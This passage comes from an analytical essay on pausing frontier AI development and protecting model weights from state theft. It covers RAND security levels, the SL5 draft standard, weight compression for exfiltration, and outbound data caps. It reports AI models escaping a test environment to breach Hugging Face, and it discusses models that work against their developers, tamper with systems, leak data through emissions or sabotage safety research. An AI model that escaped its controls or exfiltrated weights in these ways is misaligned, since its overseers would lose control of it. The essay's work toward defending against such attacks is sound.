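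A covert project that stole a model would have few chips, perhaps the 1.5% that inspectors would miss in Astral Codex Ten's account of *AI 2040*. Suppose it moves at a tenth of the leader's full pace. If the stolen model is 12 months short of the danger threshold at the leader's full pace, the project needs ten years to reach it, about as long as the slowdown. If the model is three months short, the project needs two and a half years.

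A theft does the most damage early in a Plan C pause but late in the *AI 2040* slowdown. In a Plan C pause, the model stays at one level, so an early theft removes the most time. In *AI 2040*, the parties raise the capability ceiling over the years, so a later theft gives the covert project a model much closer to the threshold. The project may also have better chips by then. Security in *AI 2040* therefore has to be strongest in the last years before the handoff, when the agreement may already be weakening.

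A party with a covert project could take weights that its own companies had trained, instead of stealing from its treaty partner, if it could get them out of data centers that the other side was auditing. Inspectors therefore have to prevent weights from leaving even when the data center's owner wants them to leave.

Inspections would themselves reveal some secrets. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China let each other's inspectors into their leading AI companies, with access to work logs, internal messages and code. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, argue that this would change little because states can already steal such information. They may be right, but if the agreement collapsed, the United States would have a smaller lead. A government that had counted on Plan B as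 its fallback might find that it had only a few months.

### Repeated and undetected thefts

After one successful theft, the rival gains almost nothing from another until the leader resumes development and builds a better model. If a rival could steal the newest model every four months and put it to use within one month, the leader would never have exclusive use of a model for more than five months. If the leader keeps two of those months in reserve, it could never pause for longer than three months, however large its lead appeared.

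A leader that knows about the first theft can make a second much harder. A second theft may also be less attractive to a rival that is only two or three months behind, because the rival would gain less from it, and the operation would take time to prepare and might fail. But it becomes more attractive if the leader's progress speeds up, because the same gap then represents much more progress.

An undetected theft is worse, since the leader keeps pausing. In the nine-month example, the leader restarts at month 7, believing it is two months ahead. But a rival that has been using the stolen model since month 3, at half the leader's speed, is actually two months ahead of the leader, measured at the leader's pace. If the leader has just made its handoff, its AIs will plan careful checks on their successors, wrongly assuming they have time to carry them out.

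In his security forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean assumes that the US government would discover the theft within a month. In the example, a leader that learned of the theft at month 3 and restarted at once would be level with the rival. Because the leader is twice as fast, it could rebuild a two-month reserve by month 5. But it would have to make two months of progress past the level where it had meant to stop, a third of the way to the danger threshold, using models it had not yet made trustworthy.

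A false alarm is also harmful. If a leader ended its pause because of an unusual data transfer that turned out to be a routine backup, it would give up months of safety work for nothing.

### Why a theft might end the pause

In *AI 2027*, the theft leads officials to see AI as an arms race. The president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Seven months later, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and asks OpenBrain to stop using the model. Managers are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive proposes more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

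OpenBrain's managers could have stopped for a few months to investigate if the company still had the six-month lead it held before the theft. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one ending in which the company keeps racing and another in which it slows down. They based the racing ending on what seemed most plausible to them, although they think slowing down is the better choice.

A theft makes it easier to argue for ending a pause. The leading developer was willing to wait because nobody else had a model as good, and now somebody does. If it keeps waiting, a less careful developer may be the first to build superintelligence. Critics of the pause can also argue that it has helped only the thief. Fear of a theft can have a similar effect, since managers who expect to lose the weights within months may prefer to use them while they still have a lead.

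Whether this reasoning is sound depends on how dangerous going ahead would be. Suppose the leader thinks that an immediate handoff would carry a 50% risk of an AI takeover, that a full pause would reduce this to 20%, and that the risk is 70% if the rival overtakes it. Continuing the pause is then better as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 60%. A leader with more confidence in its current model, who put the risk of an immediate handoff at only 30%, should restart once the chance of being overtaken was above 20%.

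Racing also doesn't stop further thefts. Choussat and Khoja argue that a country developing AI at full speed would probably soon lose its secrets anyway, and its rival would match its algorithms. A leader that responds to a theft by building a stronger model under the same weak security may give the thief a better model to steal. Fixing the security first would do more to protect its lead, and it can do that during a pause.

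The rival may have its own reasons for caution. Choussat and Khoja reject the argument that the United States has "no choice but to race" because it could not check what China was doing. They point out that mass unemployment, terrorism and rogue AI would threaten both countries wherever the systems came from. They think that if the United States slowed down after a serious shock and offered mutual inspections, China would have a strong incentive to accept. A theft might make Washington more willing to make that offer, since it would no longer have much of a lead to give up, but it would also make China harder to trust. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 but still fears losing the race. It approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success.

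Greenblatt and his co-author also consider a company that keeps pausing even though it will be overtaken. It would put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whichever developer makes the handoff. They doubt this is politically feasible, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead, and competitors might not use the results properly.

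## What security level a slowed takeoff requires

The likelihood of theft depends on how hard a rival tries and how well the leader protects the weights. Most discussions of both use a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, from password guessing to armed break-ins, and had the experts judge which kinds of attacker could use each one.

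### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and each security level should stop the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same classes to study how to protect unpublished training methods. The budgets in the table are upper limits for a single operation.

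| Attacker | People | Time and budget | Starting position | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with some expertise | Several days, $1,000 | Nothing in place | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks, $10,000 | Own hacking tools | SL2 |
| OC3: criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months, $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 |
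| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, in several professions | A year, $10 million | State help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years, $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

Insiders first appear in OC3, so a company at SL2 has not planned for theft by its own staff. An OC4 operation has ten times the budget of an OC3 operation, and an OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. A state can do more than these budgets suggest, because it can reuse tools it developed for earlier operations.

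The most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A state that thought the leader's weights could decide who builds superintelligence would have good reason to make stealing them a top priority. A leader that slows down should therefore expect an OC5 attack once models can automate research.

RAND's definitions become more tentative at the top of the scale. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, but one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones. RAND does not give a probability or time period for any level. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

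### Risk over a long slowdown

A longer slowdown gives a thief more time. Greenblatt has put a number on SL5 that makes it possible to estimate the effect. In an online discussion of a safety plan, he took it to mean that a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80% to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. If security holds for a period t with probability p, and each period is independent of the others, the chance of a theft over a slowdown of length T is

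1 − p^(T/t)

Ten years contain five two-year periods. At 90%, the chance of a theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. At 80%, it is 67%.

In his security forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean uses a different standard, counting weights as secure at a given level if the matching attacker would have a 95% chance of failing to steal them in under two months. This sounds stricter than Greenblatt's reading but covers a much shorter time. If the attacker keeps trying, the chance of a theft reaches 26% within a year.

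| Length of slowdown | Greenblatt's SL5, at 90% | Greenblatt's SL5, at 80% | Dean's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| 1 year | 5% | 11% | 26% |
| 3 years | 15% | 28% | 60% |
| 10 years | 41% | 67% | 95% |

The risk is small for the slowdowns that companies have tried so far. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). At Greenblatt's 80%, six weeks would carry a risk of about 1%. But short delays can grow, and Amodei said he could extend this one if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

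Under Plan C, SL5 would also be enough if Greenblatt's figures are right. In the earlier example of a leader with a nine-month lead, a theft shortens the pause only if it happens before month 8. The chance of that is 3% to 7% by Greenblatt's figures and 19% by Dean's.

Plan A is much more demanding. To keep the risk of a security failure at 10% over ten years, the risk in each two-year period would have to be about 2%, compared with Greenblatt's 10% to 20%.

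### How far to trust the arithmetic

These figures assume that the risk is constant and independent from one period to the next, that the attacks never stop, and that the weights stay worth stealing.

Independence is probably the weakest assumption, because much of the uncertainty is about whether the defense works at all. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a data center has no flaw a rival could exploit, and a 10% chance that it has one the rival would find within two years. The chance of theft is then 10% over two years and still 10% over ten. The ten-year chance of theft implied by Greenblatt's 90% could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 41%. A few years without a detected theft would be only weak evidence that the defense was sound, since RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before being discovered.

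The risk could also rise or fall over time. Attackers learn how a system works, recruit its staff and wait for new flaws in its software. An OC5 operation lasts for years, so Dean's two-month window may make a patient attacker look weaker than it is. But the leader can also repair flaws as it finds them. A pause should help, because the leader is no longer rebuilding its systems for each new model.

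A state might not attack continuously. RAND describes top-priority operations as infrequent even for the most advanced states, and a state that had failed twice might try to steal the leader's methods instead of its weights. But several states might try at once. If two states each had an independent 10% chance of success every two years, the risk of at least one theft in ten years would be 65%, compared with 41% for one state.

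Stolen weights keep their value during a Plan C pause, but in *AI 2040* the capability ceiling rises over the years, so weights stolen early would be of little use to a covert project with few chips. If only a theft in the last two years before the handoff could give such a project a dangerous model, the relevant risk is 10% to 20%, though the chance of at least one theft over the decade is much higher.

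These doubts change the answer by a few percentage points for a pause of a few months, but they matter far more over ten years. Nobody can say with confidence whether SL5 would make a theft unlikely over that longer period or only delay it.

### The level needed at each stage

As long as AI contributes little to research, a leader can tolerate a state stealing one of its models. In *AI 2027*, stealing Agent-1 would have sped up China's overall progress by only about a quarter. SL3 would be a reasonable target at this stage because it should stop criminals and most insiders, who might otherwise sell or publish the weights.

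Greenblatt wants SL5 in place once AI speeds up AI research tenfold. He wants the same level of protection in place soon afterward for algorithmic secrets and against unauthorized use of the model inside the company, such as a foreign state secretly running weapons research on the company's own chips. He acknowledges that "tenfold" is ambiguous. If it refers only to research labor, overall progress might be only about three times as fast. He would still want SL5 in that case, though protection against states might not be the most urgent problem.

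*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, gives a similar answer. It is mainly for companies approaching fully automated AI research. The task force is a nonprofit founded in 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists.

The leading AI companies set their own requirements in safety frameworks, which match precautions to dangerous capabilities. The table compares the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and OpenAI with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December.

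| Source | When the requirement applies | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI speeds up AI research tenfold | SL5 |
| Thiergart and colleagues | A company approaches fully automated AI research | SL5 |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Roughly SL4 |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | AI can do AI research almost without people | Roughly SL4 |
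| OpenAI (2025) | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A "Critical" standard, to be defined later |

The companies set lower requirements than the two outside sources and don't firmly promise to meet them. Anthropic presents SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, which it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused for safety while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, but doesn't commit to reaching a particular security level. Google DeepMind also described its levels as recommendations and said its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. OpenAI reserved the right, under certain conditions, to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably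 dangerous model without them.

Anthropic's recommendation also seems too low for its own goal. Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that stolen weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a top-tier state backed the thieves. SL4, as RAND defines it, protects against a state's standard operations but not its top-priority ones. Anthropic adds that security should match the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety agreement, which would point to SL5 if China had not joined one. Developers inside the agreement would not have to treat each other as threats, much as the parties to Plan A work under a common limit.

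A deliberate slowdown could also prevent a company from meeting the second of Anthropic's tests, a doubling of the pace of progress. Since version 3.4, steady overall progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. A company deliberately holding back its progress would therefore have to rely mainly on the first test, which is whether its models could replace its researchers.

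Earlier versions of the policy were firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that approach with a commitment to delay development in two situations that depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that meets its threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

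This is close to a commitment to carry out Plan C, but it depends on the company having a lead, which a theft could end. If the company learned that a rival had its weights, the commitment would no longer apply. The company could still choose to wait, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

A company also has to decide on SL5 well before it needs it. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch it on within six months. Many Plan C pauses would not last much longer than that, so a company that waited until its models reached Min-H, the level at which the pause normally begins, might not have SL5 until the pause was nearly over. Even the 2028 or 2029 target may be too late. The draft, published in March 2026, cites Amodei's view that AI may be one to two years from building its successors by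 itself, which would mean between spring 2027 and spring 2028.

Even SL5 may not be enough for the last years of an international slowdown. RAND mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret. It warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights if their own country's intelligence services use state power at home. Under Plan A, a government that wanted its own companies' weights for a covert project could send police or soldiers to the data center.

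### The dispute over whether SL5 is possible

A commenter called jbash, who had worked in formal security, objected to Greenblatt's remarks about SL5. jbash first took a "top 3 priority" attack to mean one that ranked alongside the survival of the Chinese state, and thought 80% protection against it for two years was out of the question. Greenblatt meant one of China's three most important cyberattacks of the year. After he explained that he was referring to RAND's OC5, jbash still did not think anyone could protect "a file that's in use" for that long.

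A company could keep an unused copy of the weights offline in a vault, but a model doing safety research has to be in the memory of many chips, take instructions from staff and send back results. Each connection, and each person who maintains the machines, gives an attacker a possible way in. jbash added that RAND had left out many standard spying techniques. Formal security levels also tend to measure how well an organization enforces its policy, and even perfect enforcement does not help against an attack the policy does not cover.

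jbash's other objection was that companies would never adopt the measures. The requirements to isolate the weights from other networks and to control the whole supply chain would each be enough to put them off. In jbash's experience, organizations that asked for a high level of assurance would refuse the only way to get it, then put in something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. Security good enough to work would practically shut a company down and leave the lead to a less careful one. jbash therefore leaned toward preparing for the aftermath of a theft, although companies might resist that too, since they would have to admit that their defenses would probably fail.

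RAND's experts were just as divided. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. They agreed much more about the lower levels. States keep their best operations secret, so outsiders have little evidence to settle the question.

The objection about files in use has at least a partial answer. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that would run trained models behind one-way data links, with limited connectivity, fixed software, and components whose designs engineers have checked mathematically. Such sites would be better suited to answering questions with a finished model than to safety research, in which people constantly retrain the model and examine its internal workings. Until someone builds such a site and skilled attackers test it, the proposal can't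 show that jbash is wrong.

There are some signs that companies are more willing to adopt such security than jbash expected. Thiergart and colleagues call for a network with no outside connections, and they thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security for contributing. Helping with a draft is much easier than working under the restrictions it proposes, and the acknowledgments do not imply endorsement. But Thiergart and colleagues also point out that once AI can automate research, a company's models will increasingly be valuable for internal work. The company would then lose less by cutting them off from customers than it would today.

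A company that has decided to pause has even less to lose from isolation, since it is no longer trying to build stronger models quickly, but it does lose some safety research. Suppose strict security makes that research 20% slower and leaves a 5% chance of a theft early enough to end the pause at once. The company can then expect 76% of the research it would complete at full speed in an undisturbed pause (0.8 × 0.95). Looser security that did not slow the work would be better only if it kept the chance of an early theft below 24%. If strict security halved the pace of research, looser security would be better up to a chance of just over 50%. The case for SL5 therefore depends on how much it slows research as well as how well it prevents theft.

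The importance of this dispute depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If jbash is right and the best achievable protection has only a 50% chance of preventing theft for two years, it would have an 84% chance of preventing theft during a six-month pause and, at the same rate, a 3% chance over ten years. Plan C could survive with much worse security than Greenblatt hopes for, but a ten-year slowdown could not depend on keeping the weights secret.

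### When AI does the hacking

RAND measures attackers by their people, time and money, and published its scale before AI agents could carry out serious intrusions on their own. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. They took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

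Later findings showed that, weeks before this break-in, the agents had worked together to exploit a flaw in the infrastructure OpenAI used for its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the models were running without the safeguards used in its products, and that the main model was a research prototype the company never meant to release. A thief could also run stolen weights without those safeguards.

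An attack that takes a weekend belongs in OC1, the class for amateurs, if judged by duration, but few amateurs could break into a large technology company's systems. The incident shows that the time an attack takes is no longer a good guide to the attacker's capability. It does not show that AI can defeat SL4 or SL5, since Hugging Face was not guarding a frontier developer's weights.

RAND's definitions can accommodate some of this change because they cover any operation roughly comparable to a team of a given size, but the groups that belong in each class will change. An OC4 operation involves 100 people for a year. About 23 copies of a model, working around the clock at human speed, would put in as many hours. *AI 2027* assumes that models will work at 30 times human speed in early 2027, and at that speed a single copy would be enough. If the copies were also as skilled as the people, a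 criminal group could afford the labor of a state operation.

A smaller attacker with AI would still lack a state's other advantages, such as legal cover, control of communications networks, spies inside the company and access built up over decades. AI therefore narrows the gap between smaller attackers and states most in purely digital attacks, and much less in attacks that need agents on the ground. Criminals could now use methods that a company at SL3 had expected only from states, and a state with AI could exceed the capabilities that define OC5, on which SL5 depends.

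AI also makes repeated attempts easier. If a rival makes ten independent attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, its chance of stealing the weights is about 10% a year. With 100 such attempts, it would be about 63%. The extra attempts might all fail for the same reason, but the leader could no longer rely on attacks being rare.

The supply of unknown software flaws is changing too. RAND said SL4 needs several independent layers of protection partly because states hold large stocks of such flaws. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find severe flaws automatically. RAND warned that its ratings described what was feasible in 2024 and that some could change substantially. The ratings of digital attacks by the lower classes of attacker are probably the most out of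 date.

Defenders can use the same models. A leader with the best model can search its own systems for flaws and fix them before anyone else has a model as good. A pause gradually removes this advantage, because the leader's model stays at the same level while rivals build better ones. The chance of theft may therefore rise toward the end of the pause, even if the leader's security stays the same.

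The leader's own model may also be an attacker. SC Media reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised one of its risk estimates from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents involving its models. The estimate covers a category of risk that includes models tampering with an organization's systems. In RAND's scale, an insider has a lot of access but far fewer resources than a state. A model at Min-H could combine an insider's access with hacking skills that RAND expected only from states, and it would already be running on the machines that hold its weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a distinct kind of insider threat. Many defenses against states would also work against it, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for it.

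## How weights could be protected against a state

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, describes how a company could keep using a model for research while a powerful state tried to steal it. The draft supplements the US government's main catalogue of security controls. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings, chips and staff vetting. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards. Several measures guard against the same theft, so one can fail without exposing the weights.

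### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

Under the draft, the company trains and runs its protected models on a network with no outside connections, so a remote hacker has no path from the internet to the weights. Offices and data centers in different cities can share this network over encrypted links. Each link has two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

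The weights stay in smaller networks called Weight Enclaves, each inside a single facility. An enclave contains only the machines that need the weights to train the model, run it or study its internal workings. These machines run only programs that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers cannot type in code and try it on the spot. The rules are looser outside the enclaves, so a model inside one can design an experiment and send the code out to a machine that runs it in a confined environment. A hacker who takes over a researcher's computer still has to get past an enclave's defenses to reach the weights.

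Attackers can still get into an isolated network, for example through an infected device that someone carries in. The long links are another weak point, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether two encryption devices are enough to secure them against a state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consulting firm Gladstone AI, cites former cyber operators who consider even private fiber-optic lines between data centers highly vulnerable.

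### The outbound data limit

An intruder inside an enclave still has to get the weights out. The draft calls for hardware that caps how fast data can leave each enclave. The cap works even if nobody notices the intruder, provided the weights are much larger than the outputs researchers need.

Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a figure, because it depends on the size of the model and on how long a theft should take. Suppose a 10-terabyte file must take at least 90 days to leave. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the limit is

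10,000,000 megabytes ÷ 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.3 megabytes per second

A thief could finish much sooner by compressing the weights first. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but a thief can compress them further because the stolen copy doesn't have to work until it has been repaired with some extra training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) reports that this allows more than sixteenfold compression with little loss of ability. At that ratio, the theft would take less than six days instead of 90, so the leader has to base the limit on the compressed size.

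| Compression | Time to leave at 1.3 megabytes per second | Limit for a 90-day theft | Limit for a ten-year theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 1.3 megabytes per second | 32 kilobytes per second |
| 16-fold | 5.6 days | 80 kilobytes per second | 2 kilobytes per second |
| 100-fold | 22 hours | 13 kilobytes per second | 0.3 kilobytes per second |

The evidence for these ratios comes from small models. The sixteenfold result comes from a test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, where the compression was closer to fourteenfold. Its score on a standard knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion weights lost far more at about tenfold compression, falling from 70.5% to 48.5%, although it also got much less repair training. Brown and colleagues think larger models may compress a hundredfold or more, based on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, but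 they did not test whether such a model still works.

The ratios also assume that the original file uses two bytes per weight. If the leader's 10-terabyte file uses one, the same method achieves about half the ratio. Defenders would still be wise to plan for better compression than anyone has published, since a state may have its own methods.

A 90-day limit is enough only if the leader finds the intruder within 90 days. Advanced intruders often stay hidden for years, so a safer limit would make the theft take as long as the slowdown lasts. The limit also has to cover all the enclaves together. If five enclaves hold the same weights and each can send out 80 kilobytes per second, a thief inside all five could take a fifth of the file from each and finish in 18 days.

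Limits this low still let out a lot of text. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours covers about 720 kilobytes, so a thousand such readers would need an average of only 8 kilobytes per second. Experiments outside the enclaves need more output. If the leader runs 100,000 copies of its model, a limit of 80 kilobytes per second allows each copy about 11,500 words a day, which is enough for reports and short programs. At 2 kilobytes per second, each copy gets fewer than 300 words a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to need less output, such as deleting the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending out a short plan that a weaker model turns into code.

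Selling access to the model makes the limit much harder to keep low. Brown and colleagues consider an intruder who hides stolen data in the answers a company sends to its users. Their assumptions imply that stealing a model with 1.8 trillion weights this way would take about 16 years if users received only text, or six months with 32-fold compression. If each user also received one image a day, the theft would take four months without compression and four days with it. A leader that stops serving its best model to the public during a pause can therefore set a much stricter limit.

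### Changing the weights to protect them

Brown and colleagues also tested three defenses that alter the weights. Extra training to make a model harder to compress would lengthen a theft by only 3% to 10%, or less than a day for a six-day theft.

The researchers also tried regularly changing the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. An attacker can undo much of this mathematically. The researchers easily recovered a working version of one layer, but rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

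The most promising of the three was a watermark, a hidden label in the weights that records when and where the company stored that copy. Adding one to a single layer took a tenth of a second, and the label survived further training intact. The researchers did not test it against a thief who was trying to remove it. A watermark can't stop a theft, and the leader can read it only by getting hold of the stolen copy. It would help most after a leak like those of LLaMA and Mistral, and least against a state that ran the model in secret.

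### Shielded buildings

The data limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive. For physical protection, Thiergart and colleagues adapt the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows. People enter through two interlocking doors designed to stop anyone from following them in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

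The shielding also protects against eavesdropping on the machines. Working electronics give off radio signals and sound, and their power use varies with what they compute. The racks that hold the weights need shielding of their own, which cuts radio signals by a factor of ten billion. This shielding would also hinder a model that had learned to send messages by varying its chips' emissions.

The usual view is that such signals carry too little data to reveal the weights, but might reveal the keys that decrypt them. Harris and Harris, however, think some states may be able to extract weights directly under certain conditions. They redacted most of their evidence. The one example they describe is a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small model from its power use. That is far easier than copying the weights of a large model.

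Putting everything in one well-guarded building also creates a target for sabotage. Harris and Harris describe an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion data center for at least six months. A leader that lost its only secure site could lose its lead even if nothing was stolen.

### Chips that keep the weights encrypted

A company can encrypt stored weights, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. The commenter jbash's doubts about protecting "a file that's in use" apply most directly to these decrypted weights. The draft proposes decrypting the weights only inside the AI chip. The ordinary computer that controls the chip cannot read the chip's memory, even if a hacker has taken over that computer. The chips encrypt everything they send to each other, accept only signed programs, and detect physical tampering.

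Existing chips do only part of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the controlling computer's processor for some of the protection, and manufacturers don't expect their chips to withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations into a program that leaks data. One possible solution is to have the chip check the order of operations, and another is to combine operations into larger programs that engineers have verified. It is not yet clear whether either would work for training and safety research.

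Security features have to be designed into a chip before it is made, so a company that asks for them now will wait years. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most. Hardware that protects data during computation came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

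### Vetting and the two-person rule

A state that cannot hack its way in can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own agent hired. The draft sorts staff into five levels of access. People at the highest level are interviewed, closely monitored, and given a new background check every 13 months, and they must accept limits on the jobs they take later. Only they may enter the shielded areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Critical operations on the weights also need approval from two people.

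The two-person rule makes a lone spy much less useful. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the employees with access to a leading American company's secrets are passing them to China, roughly the rate of spying among important Manhattan Project staff. If five of 1,000 employees are spies, the chance that two picked at random are both spies is about 1 in 50,000. Spies who can choose their own shifts are much more likely to end up together, so the company has to assign the pairs itself.

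Vetting is the weak point, because a private employer can ask the questions on the government's security clearance form but cannot check the answers against government records. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens, or whether vetting can be good enough for SL5 without the government's help.

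### Suppliers and incoming data

An attacker may tamper with equipment before it reaches the data center. The draft asks companies to track their suppliers, buy critical parts from several of them, and inspect hardware with X-rays and electrical tests. Harris and Harris report that most servers contain a small management chip that keeps running when the server is off, and that one Taiwanese company makes 70% of these chips. They also found that much of the power equipment in American data centers contains Chinese parts. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense was to control every component from the mine to installation.

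Moving that much manufacturing would take years. Thiergart (2025) argues in the conference talk *Security* that there is no time for it and that other measures have to make up for untrusted parts. The isolated network and the data limit help, because a compromised component still has to get the weights out.

Someone could also plant text or code that corrupts a model when it trains on the material or reads it. The draft requires the company to keep all outside data in a separate area until it has screened it, and to have people review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current screening methods cannot stop a sophisticated attacker. During a slowdown, a corrupted model might sabotage the safety research or help with a theft.

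### What security costs research

Researchers normally change a few lines of code, run it, check the result and try again. Inside an enclave, they would have to wait for the company to test and sign each program. This would most slow work that examines the weights directly, including interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Experiments that do not need the weights can run outside the enclaves with less delay.

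Companies could let fewer people work with the weights. Dean assumed that in late 2024 about 1,000 employees of a leading company could interact with them in their daily research. He expects companies to be able to restrict access more as AI takes over research. Thiergart warned that dividing information as strictly as government programs do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also thought that government clearances took too long, that companies depended heavily on foreign staff, and that few leading engineers would move to a remote site.

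Training one model at several sites becomes very difficult under the draft, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data and the enclaves have no direct network connection to each other. Anything above the outbound limit of 80 kilobytes per second has to travel on encrypted drives. Carrying 10 terabytes a day on drives would average about 116 megabytes per second, more than 1,400 times that limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might work with one exchange a day, but they call the idea speculative.

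The financial cost is also uncertain. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Ladish had worked on security at Anthropic, but he said his estimate was not well calibrated. The company would also lose sales of its best model, because the public could not access the isolated network. It could still sell weaker models from ordinary data centers.

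### Whether a slowdown makes the costs easier to bear

A pause removes some of these drawbacks. A leader that has stopped training stronger models has less need to connect its sites, and the programs in its enclaves change less often. If people's ability to check the model's work limits safety research, as Greenblatt and his co-author expect, a strict data limit may do little to slow that research. The protections would still delay study of the weights, which matters because understanding the model is one of the main purposes of the pause.

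The leader loses more of its lead if it introduces strict security before the pause, while it is still competing. Suppose it is 12 months from Min-H, has a nine-month lead and wants to keep two months in reserve. If SL5 slows it by 20%, it needs 15 months to reach Min-H and its lead falls to six months. It can then pause for four months instead of seven. If it introduces SL5 only for the last six months of progress before Min-H, it loses one and a half months of its lead and can pause for five and a half months.

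Suppose a theft early in the pause would force the leader to end it after one month instead of seven, and SL5 would reliably prevent such a theft. Introducing SL5 six months before Min-H would then be worthwhile if the chance of such a theft without it were above 25%. Introducing it a year before Min-H would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 50%. This favors waiting, provided the leader can be sure of having SL5 in place when the pause begins.

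Security can also lengthen the lead if the rival depends on the leader's work. In the earlier case, leaks keep the rival only six months behind, and without them it would move at half the leader's pace. If strict security stopped every leak today and slowed the leader by 20%, the leader would reach Min-H in 15 months and the rival in 36, so the lead would grow from six months to 21. Protecting the weights alone would achieve much less, because the rival could still learn the leader's methods.

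A ten-year slowdown makes the costs easier to bear because it leaves time to construct new buildings and design new chips. If every developer works under the same limit and security rules, none falls behind by following the rules.

### The upgrade problem

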